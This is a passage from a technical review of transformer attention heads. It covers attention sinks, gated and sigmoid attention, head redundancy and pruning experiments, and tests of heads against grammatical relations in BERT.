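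Since the theorem covers all possible model weights, no change of optimiser or penalty on sinks could lead to an accurate solution without a sink. But Ran-Milo also proved that changing the attention formula to ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the attention weights to sum to 1, lets a model solve the task perfectly with no attention weight on the start token. Trained models with inputs of 16 tokens behaved as predicted with both kinds of attention.

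The one-layer model in the theorem has a single head and no feed-forward network or residual stream. The guarantee is much weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must put nearly all its weight on the start token at some position other than the trigger. Ran-Milo trained a model with four layers of four heads each, and one head gave the start token almost no weight while others had strong sinks. The theorem therefore can't explain why nearly every head in LLaMA3-8B has a sink. It also doesn't show how many heads in a language model have a task like the one in the theorem.

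In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) object to another of the proof's assumptions, that any pair of vectors that can occur later in the input can also occur at the second and third positions. The proof relies on this because it moves tokens to those positions. The assumption is false for a model with position vectors, such as GPT-2, because the vector for position 90 never occurs at position 2.

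They proved a version without this assumption, for heads that must copy an earlier token in some cases and output exactly zero in others. The proof assumes that the start token's value is zero, that the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs, and that the other tokens' vectors either are linearly independent or all lie on one side of a plane through the origin. If they all lie on one side, no weighted average of them can be zero. They found this one-sided arrangement in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B.

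### Keeping the tokens' vectors apart

Barbero and colleagues give a different reason for sinks. Each time a head updates a token, it mixes in information from others. After many layers, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. They call this over-mixing and measure it by how much a small change in token $i$ at the start affects token $j$ after $L$ layers. Their upper limit on this effect has the form

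$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}$$

Each path is a route information can take from $i$ to $j$ through the layers. Its contribution is a product with one factor per layer. Each factor is the attention weight for that step, summed over the heads, plus a small term for the token's own residual stream. The constant $C$ limits how much any one layer can magnify a change.

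In the example with three irrelevant tokens, a path through two such weights contributes 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11 without the sink and about 0.00004 with it, so the sink blocks most of the mixing. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. When they removed the start token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother.

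A weakness of this test is that removing the start token can break a model in other ways. In the same paper, models with about 120 million parameters, trained with the start token always in first place, lost their sinks when it was removed, and their validation loss (the average error in predicting new text) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model that has stopped working properly might spread a change more widely for reasons other than the missing sinks.

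A model trained without a start token did not have this problem. In 65% of its heads, the sink was on the first token, whatever that token was, and the model reached about the same loss, 2.70. This suggests another possible explanation for why Mistral-7B-v0.3 loses its sinks without the start token and Llama models don't. The start token may have come first more consistently in Mistral's training data.

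Súkeník and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that attention makes tokens more similar. They proved that dense attention does not always have this effect, because the value and output matrices can counteract it. They then tested LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, and found that replacing a head's attention weights with uniform ones made the tokens' vectors considerably more similar. Roughly half of the heads met a condition under which denser attention always increases similarity, and few met the condition for the opposite effect.

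### Longer contexts and larger models

If sinks prevent over-mixing, they should be stronger in models that read longer texts or have more layers. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks. Sinks became more common as the texts got longer, until the effect levelled off. The models reached similar validation losses.

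They also compared three Llama 3.1 models, counting only heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

This fits the prediction, but the larger models differ in more than depth. With the looser threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues found that Pythia was the only one of five model families in which larger models tended to have more sinks. If most heads already pass a looser threshold, it can hide a trend.

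The results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues are harder to reconcile with over-mixing. In their 7-billion-parameter models, they varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss. With a range of 1,024 to 4,096, for example, the model learned only from predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of earlier text.

| Positions that counted | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
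| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

Extending the longest context from 256 to 4,096 tokens made little difference to the sinks, while leaving out the short contexts removed most of them. Over-mixing should be worst in long contexts, so if sinks formed mainly to prevent it, the results should have been the reverse. The two sets of experiments don't directly contradict each other, because the clearest contrast in the smaller models is with texts of 128 tokens, shorter than any in the table, and the table's models are nearly 60 times larger. But preventing over-mixing in long texts can't be the main reason for the sinks in these 7-billion-parameter models.

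Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks bias heads towards nearby tokens, which matter most for predictions with little context. They also observe that heads with a sink give most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens.

The sink can't produce this preference on its own. It adds one term to the softmax denominator, which reduces all the other weights by the same factor, so the ratio between a near and a distant token stays the same. But it can keep a short-range head mostly inactive when nothing nearby matches. If there are 1,000 distant tokens, each with a score of 0, and no nearby match, the distant tokens get all the weight without a sink. A sink with a score of 12 cuts their total to 0.6%, and a nearby token with a score of 17 would still get 99%. On this reading, the short-range explanation is a special case of the no-op explanation.

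### Why models rarely attend to the current token instead

A token could also avoid mixing by attending only to itself, which would appear as a dark main diagonal in the attention map. Preventing over-mixing therefore doesn't explain why models develop sinks instead. Súkeník and colleagues found that 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on the main diagonal.

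They argue that sinks need smaller weights. Most training methods penalise large weights, a practice known as weight decay. For a sink, every query has to match one key. For a diagonal, each token's query has to match its own key better than any other, which requires a separate direction for each token. With a start token and $T$ other tokens whose vectors are all at right angles, the costs of the combined query and key matrix are

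$$\text{sink: } \kappa\sqrt{T+1} \qquad \text{diagonal: } \kappa(T+1)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how far the chosen token's score must exceed the others. For 100 tokens in total, the sink costs $10\kappa$ and the diagonal $100\kappa$.

The comparison between a sink and a diagonal is closer when a token benefits from the update it gets by attending to itself, because with a sink the feed-forward network has to supply that update at some extra cost. Súkeník and colleagues trained single transformer blocks on a copying task that required this update. For contexts of more than 100 tokens, the total cost grew in proportion to about $T^{0.09}$ with a sink and $T^{0.94}$ with a diagonal. Doubling the context would raise the cost by about 6% with a sink and 92% with a diagonal.

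Two sets of training runs partly support this argument. When Gu and colleagues raised the weight decay in their small models from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of heads with a sink rose from 18.18% to 41.08%. With no weight decay, the share was still 15.20%. In the larger models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, turning weight decay off lowered the share from 46.0% to 33.8%. Pressure towards small weights evidently encourages sinks, but most of them form without it.

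### A learned key that belongs to no token

If the first token only holds unused attention, a model with a better place to put that attention should stop using the first token. Gu and colleagues tested this with Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens. In the standard design, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run. Replacing the first token of every training text with a random one raised the share of heads with a sink to 27.03%, which confirms that the token's meaning isn't the cause.

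They then gave each head an extra key $k^*$ that the model learned in training but that belonged to no token. Its value was fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. The weights on the real tokens became

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

With the extra key, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.18% to zero, and 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key instead. Validation loss hardly changed, from 3.73 to 3.72. Massive activations also disappeared, presumably because the model no longer had to make the first token's vector stand out.

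Gu and colleagues also fixed the extra key's value at vectors of different lengths:

| Length of the extra key's value | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

As attention to the extra key added more to the output, the models stopped using it and went back to using the first token as the sink, whose value they could learn to keep small. The experiment is strong evidence for the no-op explanation, at least in small models, because it changes the sink's value directly and shows the effect on training.

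OpenAI built a simpler version into gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in 2025. Each head has one learned number $b$ in the softmax denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

With $b = 5$, three irrelevant tokens with scores of 0 get about 2% of the weight between them, as in the first example, but the other 98% goes to no token, so the weights on real tokens no longer sum to 1. Unlike the score of Gu's extra key, $b$ is the same for every query, so a head can switch on for a particular token only by giving a real match a score well above $b$.

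### Attention without a fixed total

Removing the fixed total altogether tests the softmax explanation more directly. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. Three irrelevant tokens with scores of −5 would each get a weight of 0.007, so no sink would be necessary.

| Attention in the 60-million-parameter models | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
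|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, with weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.24% | 3.74 |

Gu and colleagues divided each of the plain sigmoid model's attention weights by their total afterwards so that they could apply the sink measure. The third row is the most informative because the sinks return when only the fixed total is restored and the sigmoid is kept.

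At 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid lowered the share of heads with a sink from 45.11% to 2.46%. The loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07, so the advantage seen in the small models was absent at this size.

### Gated attention

A gate leaves softmax in place and switches the head's output off afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. The most effective multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

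$$y_i' = y_i \odot \sigma(x_i W^G)$$

Here $y_i$ is the weighted sum of values before the output projection, $W^G$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $x_i$ is the normalised vector of the token the head is updating. If the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. The gate cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding a similar or greater number of parameters elsewhere lowered perplexity to 5.953 at best, so extra size alone doesn't explain the gain.

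Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 7-billion-parameter models and tested more kinds of gate. The two columns below measure different things, so their similar baselines are a coincidence, but the pattern is the same in both.

| Gate | Average attention on the first token (Qiu and colleagues) | Heads with a sink (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.0% |
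| Separate for each coordinate of each head | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| Depends only on the token's position | – | 41.1% |
| Depends only on the token's starting vector | – | 31.1% |
| Applied to the values before mixing | 29.7% | – |
| Cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | – |

The gates that remove most of the sink can switch off individual heads, and they respond to the token's current vector, which reflects the context. A gate on the values depends on the tokens the head draws from, so it can't switch the head off for one token and leave it on for another. A gate that can't go below 0.5 never switches a head off, and nearly all of the sink remains. This is what we would expect if the sink were a substitute for an off switch. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that perplexity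 stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 with every kind of gate.

Gated models also performed better on texts longer than those they were trained on. When Qiu and colleagues extended two models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their position encoding, the gated model scored 58.82 on a long-text benchmark at 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary model scored 31.65. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes, but they did not test this separately.

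Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied how the gate affects training. The gradient of the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the first token's value $v_1$ is

$$\nabla_{v_1} \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \alpha_{t1}\, \Gamma_t\, \delta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output for token $t$, and $\Gamma_t$ multiplies each coordinate by its gate. Without gates, a sink collects gradients from every token that attends to it, so the sum can become very large. Gates near zero shrink each term, even if the attention weights stay the same.

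Kim and colleagues trained two models with the 410-million-parameter Pythia design, one ordinary and one gated. The gradient of the first token's value was 25.4 times the average for other tokens in the ordinary model and 5.7 times in the gated one. With gating, the average attention on the first token fell from 8.4% to 1.3%, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67. The drop in activation fits an earlier proposal that massive activations arise in response to these concentrated gradients.

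They also asked whether the gate targets the sink or shrinks everything. In a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters, the gate reduced patterns aligned with the sink to 4.7% of their raw strength and other patterns to 4.4%, which is practically no difference. A difference appeared only after they rescaled each coordinate to the same variance. Patterns aligned with the sink then kept 74.0% of their strength, and others kept 94.5%.

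Kim and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, uses this gate. Gates and learned sink terms are therefore both used in widely available models, and a language model need not give the first token a large share of attention.

### Are attention maps easier to read without sinks?

Ran-Milo and Su et al. both point out that sinks make attention maps harder to read. If a sink takes 98% of the weight, differences among the other tokens are almost invisible. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can be misleading. In the first example, it would give each irrelevant token a weight of one third, as if all three were useful to the head. It would also hide the sink's share, which indicates how far the head is switched off.

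The best evidence that removing sinks helps comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their sinks tend to fall on background patches with little information. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) added a few learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The registers took over the role of the background patches, and the attention maps became smoother, with fewer stray bright spots. Smoother maps are easier to relate to the objects in an image, but that alone doesn't show that they reflect what the model uses.

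The language-model experiments in this section do not include a comparable test. In one layer studied by Qiu and colleagues, the gate cut attention to the first token from 83% to 4%, leaving much more of the weight on other tokens. They measured sinks, perplexity and benchmark scores, but did not test whether the remaining weights match grammatical relations or semantic roles any better. A direct test would train the same model with and without a gate and compare how often the heads pick out the agent across different constructions.

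Gating also makes attention maps harder to interpret. In an ordinary model, the map shows when a head is inactive, because the head's weight goes to the sink. In a gated model, the gate can turn a head off, and the map doesn't include the gate's values. The most effective gate in Qiu's experiments had an average value of only 0.116. A head could give 90% of its weight to "tiger" when it updates "punched", and the gate could then multiply the result by 0.01. The map would look like clear evidence of an agent head, although the head had added almost nothing.

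## Repeated patterns across heads and similar heads within a layer

BERT-base has 144 heads, but most of their attention maps have one of a few shapes. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted the maps into five types:

| Type | What the map shows |
|---|---|
| Vertical | Most tokens attend to the same token, usually [CLS] or [SEP] |
| Diagonal | Each token attends to the previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of these two patterns |
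| Block | In an input with two sentences, tokens attend within their own sentence |
| Heterogeneous | Anything else |

To estimate how common each type is, they fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on several language-understanding tasks. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and used them to train an image classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.86 (a score of 1 would mean no false matches and no misses). They then ran it on maps from up to 1,000 examples per task.

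The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, to 61% on QQP, where it judges whether two questions mean the same thing. These tasks are very similar, so the share probably depends on the texts as well as the task.

Kovaleva and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on the share of heads that encode structure beyond adjacency and separators. The classifier uses only the shape of an attention map, not the words, so it can't distinguish a head that reliably attends to agents from one that spreads its weight at random.

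Even the upper bound is not strict, because a regular map can hide some structure. In the layer 8 head that Clark and colleagues describe, direct objects attend to their verbs and most other words attend to [SEP]. Its map would be mostly a vertical stripe, so the classifier could easily label it vertical. When Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects, all the candidates had diagonal maps, because English subjects and verbs are often neighbours.

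*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) lets an attention head have several labels. For each possible function, it lists the tokens that a head with that function should attend to. The head's score for that function is its average weight on those tokens divided by its average weight on all tokens in the input, so a score of 1 means no preference. If a head gives half its weight to the two [SEP] tokens in an input of 128 tokens, its score for separators is 0.25 ÷ (1/128) = 32. The same head can also score well on a grammatical relation.

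They also found that a few unusual inputs can inflate a head's average score. One head averaged more than 3, but a significance test could not confirm that its true mean was above 3. Counts based on averages can therefore assign a function to a head that performs it on only a few inputs.

### Measuring how similar two heads are

Clark and colleagues compared all pairs of BERT's heads to see whether heads in the same layer behave alike. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the attention weights that two heads assign when updating the same token, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

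$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log_2\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

The divergence is 0 if the weights are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if the heads attend to entirely different tokens. Clark and colleagues added up the divergences over all tokens in their data. They then plotted the heads as points on a plane, with distances that matched the divergences as closely as possible.

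The heads formed several clear clusters, which often corresponded to behaviours such as attending to the next token or to [SEP]. Heads in the same layer were often fairly close together. This surprised Clark and colleagues, because earlier work had found that encouraging heads to differ can improve machine translation.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training, may explain why heads in the same layer behave similarly. If dropout removes one head's weight on an important word, another head that attends to the same word can still pass on its information, so training might favour some redundancy. They did not test this by training a model without attention dropout.

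A shared attention sink can also make heads look alike. Suppose two heads are updating "punched" in "The tiger punched the panther", and each gives 0.9 of its attention weight to a sink. One gives the remaining 0.1 to "tiger" and the other to "panther", so their weights on the sink, "tiger" and "panther" are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). The table compares them by Jensen-Shannon divergence and by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

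| Weights compared | Cosine similarity | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| With the sink | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Without the sink, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two heads look almost identical when the attention sink is included, but the rest of their attention does not overlap, since one attends to the agent and the other to the patient.

Shared attention sinks could explain some of the clustering by layer in BERT. The distances Clark et al. measured between heads include attention to special tokens and punctuation, and the main sink changes with depth. Heads in the same layer would therefore be close even if the rest of their attention had little in common.

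The same caution applies to *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), which compared whole attention maps by cosine similarity in small GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers. Heads within the same layer were most alike in early and late layers and most distinct in middle layers. Bali and colleagues also trained each design several times from different random starting weights, and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, these matches had an average similarity of 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5.

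Similarity between the copies fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but the causal mask alone would produce some of the drop. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the map is the same for every head. If two heads put all their weight on one token in each row and agree only in the first row, their cosine similarity is 1/5 = 0.2 with five tokens and 1/50 = 0.02 with fifty.

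### Equal maps with different outputs

Two heads with exactly the same attention map can still move different information, because each has its own value and output matrices. If both heads have the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, their combined output, leaving out constants, is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j \left(W^V_1 W^O_1 + W^V_2 W^O_2\right)$$

Two heads with the same attention map have redundant queries and keys, but their values can differ, so the pair acts like a single head with longer value vectors. In BERT-base, each head's value vectors have 64 coordinates, so the two heads together can move up to 128 numbers from "tiger" to "punched". One head could pass on that the tiger is animate, and the other that the noun is singular.

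Heads with different attention maps can also have the same effect. If one head puts all its weight on [CLS] and another puts all its weight on [SEP], their maps have a cosine similarity of 0, but both heads output almost nothing if the two value vectors are short. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) therefore compares the heads' weight matrices instead of their attention maps.

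### Duplicate, idle and backup heads

Removing heads shows more directly whether a model needs them all. But a model can lose a head without harm for several reasons:

- A duplicate head moves information that another head also moves.
- An idle head adds almost nothing on the current input.
- A backup head adds little while another head is working, but takes over if that head is missing.

Suppose that the model needs what head A does, and that head B is a duplicate of A, idle, or a backup for A. Removing the heads separately and together gives different results:

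| Head B | Remove only A | Remove only B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of A | Little harm | Little harm | Serious harm |
| Idle | Serious harm | No harm | Same harm as removing A |
| Backup for A | Little harm | Little harm | Serious harm |

Removing one head at a time can therefore make two heads look useless when the model needs at least one of them. Duplicates and backups give the same results in the table, but they can be told apart by measuring B's output with and without A. B's output changes when A is removed if B is a backup, and stays about the same if B is a duplicate.

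### Removing heads from translation models and BERT

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed one head at a time by setting its output to zero. Their English-to-French translation model had 96 heads in its encoder and a BLEU score of 36.05. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to the score for only eight of the 96, and in four of those cases the score rose. The largest drop from removing any one head was 0.53 points.

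They then removed all the heads in a layer except the best one. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this caused no significant loss in any of the 12 layers. Most layers of the translation model also worked with one head. Some needed more, especially in the decoder's attention to the source sentence. Keeping only one head there lowered the BLEU score by 1.55 points in the fifth layer and 13.56 in the sixth and last. This makes sense, because these heads supply the decoder with information about the source sentence.

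To remove heads from many layers at once, Michel and colleagues needed an order of removal. They multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, normally 1, and estimated the head's importance from how strongly the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in that number:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. When the least important heads were removed first, about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT could be removed without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. Most heads were therefore dispensable individually but not collectively. We would expect this if many heads were duplicates or backups, but also if many heads each made a small contribution.

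The differences between heads develop during training. In a smaller German-to-English model, Michel and colleagues found that removing heads after one or two passes through the training data lowered the score in proportion to the number removed, so the heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score.

Voita and colleagues removed many more heads by letting the encoder adapt. They gave each head a gate that could close completely, added a penalty for open gates, and continued training. Pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads in their English-to-Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU, and pruning 44 of 48 in a model trained on film subtitles lowered it by 0.25.

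As the number of heads fell, the remaining heads took on some functions of the removed ones. For example, positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. These heads were not necessarily backups, which take over without retraining, because the extra training changed their weights.

Voita and colleagues also pruned heads throughout the English-to-Russian model, including the decoder, and compared the pruned models with ones that had the same number of heads from the start.

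| Heads left, out of 144 | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

At every size, the pruned model did better than a model trained from scratch with the same number of heads. Extra heads therefore seem to help during training, even if they can be removed afterward. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important functions when a model starts with few of them.

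### Heads that lower the score

Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled a head by replacing its attention weights with $1/L$ for an input of $L$ tokens. Every token then gets the same weight, but the head still uses its values and output projection.

Disabling some heads raised BERT's scores on every task tested. Across tasks, the largest gain from disabling one head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on a test of sentence similarity to 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On two other tasks, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

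Some of the gains from disabling a single head may be luck, because each is the best result among 144 heads on that task. But on MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head also raised the score on average, and picking the best head cannot explain that. Disabling either of the two heads whose attention best matched FrameNet's semantic roles did not lower accuracy on any task.

Giving a head uniform attention weights differs from removing it, especially if the head is idle. A head with nearly all its weight on [SEP] adds very little, but with uniform weights it adds the average of every token's value, so the test can make an idle head active. The test can also leave a head almost unchanged if its attention is already nearly uniform. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT's lower layers, particularly the first, that attend broadly over the whole sentence and typically give no word more than 10%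 of their weight. This may partly explain why BERT can do so well without the first layer's learned attention.

### Do irregular maps mark important heads?

If heterogeneous maps contain the linguistic information that a model needs, heads with such maps should survive pruning more often. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky tested this on nine language-understanding tasks in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020). They pruned heads and feed-forward networks from fine-tuned BERT while the model kept at least 90% of its performance, and repeated this with five random initializations of the task-specific layer.

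They then classified the maps of the heads that survived all five runs. Surviving was almost uncorrelated with having heterogeneous, or irregular, attention. The correlation was 0.015, and 0.025 when they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales.

This is compatible with Voita's finding that heads with positional and grammatical functions are the last to be pruned in translation models. Positional heads have diagonal maps, and Prasanna and colleagues found many diagonal maps among the heads that survived pruning. The heterogeneous category is also so broad that a few important linguistic heads could go unnoticed among many unimportant ones.

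The heads left after pruning also differed from run to run. Agreement between the five runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At any point in the pruning, most heads had low importance scores, so small differences could decide which ones were removed. When Prasanna and colleagues retrained the selected parts from BERT's original weights, a random selection of the same size usually did about as well, which suggests that many different sets of heads can work after retraining.

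### Heads that are idle only on some inputs

Whether a head is idle can also depend on the text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little.

They first studied this in a one-layer model with a single head. In its training text, each character usually depended only on the one before it. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the text instead repeated the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the previous character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. The start token had the shortest value vector, so the head was dormant except at triggers.

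Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. Anyone who studied this head only on Wikipedia would conclude that the model doesn't need it.

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* accounts for this by choosing a different set of heads to remove for each input. The experiments used 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families and 12 measures of inactivity. For each measure, the researchers set the outputs of the least active heads to zero and checked accuracy on MMLU. The table shows the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

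| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output divided by the average for its layer, which was the best of the 12 measures for eight of the 14 models. In OLMo, attention to the first token was a particularly poor measure, so many heads with a sink were still doing something useful, and many idle heads had no strong sink on the first token. The last column slightly overstates the results because it uses whichever measure did best on the same test. The researchers removed all these heads at once, so duplicates could explain the result only if a working copy of each remained.

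### Pruning by attention to the start token

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used attention sinks to decide which heads to remove permanently. They measured each head's average weight on the start token while the model answered MMLU questions. Removing any one head with a high average barely changed MMLU accuracy in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B. Removing one with a low average had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

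They then pruned the heads with the highest averages, without retraining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at a pruning ratio of 12.5%. The first row for each model is the average over eight multiple-choice tests, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs.

| Model and test | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, multiple choice | 64.8 | 64.1 |
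| Gemma-3-4B, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 39.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 75.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 86.1 | 31.7 |

On multiple-choice tests, pruning by sink did better than two standard methods based on the size of weights and activations, which scored 54.3 and 59.4 with Gemma-3-4B. But after this pruning, Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems, which require the model to write out an answer. Some of the removed heads may have been dormant on multiple-choice questions but active when the model works through a calculation, though Sok and colleagues did not test this explanation.

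The method also needs an ordinary softmax. In gpt-oss, a learned term in the softmax denominator can absorb unused attention, so an idle head may give the start token hardly any weight. Sok and colleagues note that their score could then no longer rank the heads.

Pruning heads by their average attention to a sink would be especially risky for a head that links verbs to their agents. In a 20-token sentence with two verbs, such a head might be needed only at the verbs. If it gave the start token all its weight at the other 18 tokens and none at the verbs, its average weight on the start token would be 0.9, and it would be among the first heads pruned.

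## Heads tested against grammatical relations and semantic roles

A head that links verbs to their agents may be active at only one or two words in a sentence, so researchers looking for such heads check them word by word against annotated sentences. Most of these tests concern grammar.

### Direct objects and noun modifiers in BERT

Clark and colleagues tested BERT-base on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The tiger punched the panther", for example, "tiger" depends on "punched" as its subject, and "panther" as its direct object. BERT splits about 8% of the words in this data into several tokens. For these words, the researchers added up the attention weights going to the tokens and averaged the attention weights coming from them.

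Suppose that a relation $r$ occurs $N_r$ times in the data, and that the word at position $i$ depends on the word at position $g(i)$. The accuracy of head $h$ and the fixed-offset baseline are then

$$A_{h,r} = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} = g(i)\Big], \qquad B_r = \max_d \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\,i + d = g(i)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first formula counts how often the head's largest weight falls on the right word, and the second counts how often the right word is at the best single distance $d$. Clark and colleagues also tested each head in the opposite direction, from the governing word to its dependent.

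For direct objects, the best positional offset for finding the verb is two words back from the object. This works for "punched the panther" but not for "punched the old panther", where the verb is three words back. The table gives percentages, with the dependent word in bold.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | gave **up** | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | **the** tiger | 94.3 | 51.7 |
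| Direct object | punched the **panther** | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | **was** punched | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | by the **tiger** | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | **old** tiger | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifier | **stock** price | 70.4 | 70.2 |
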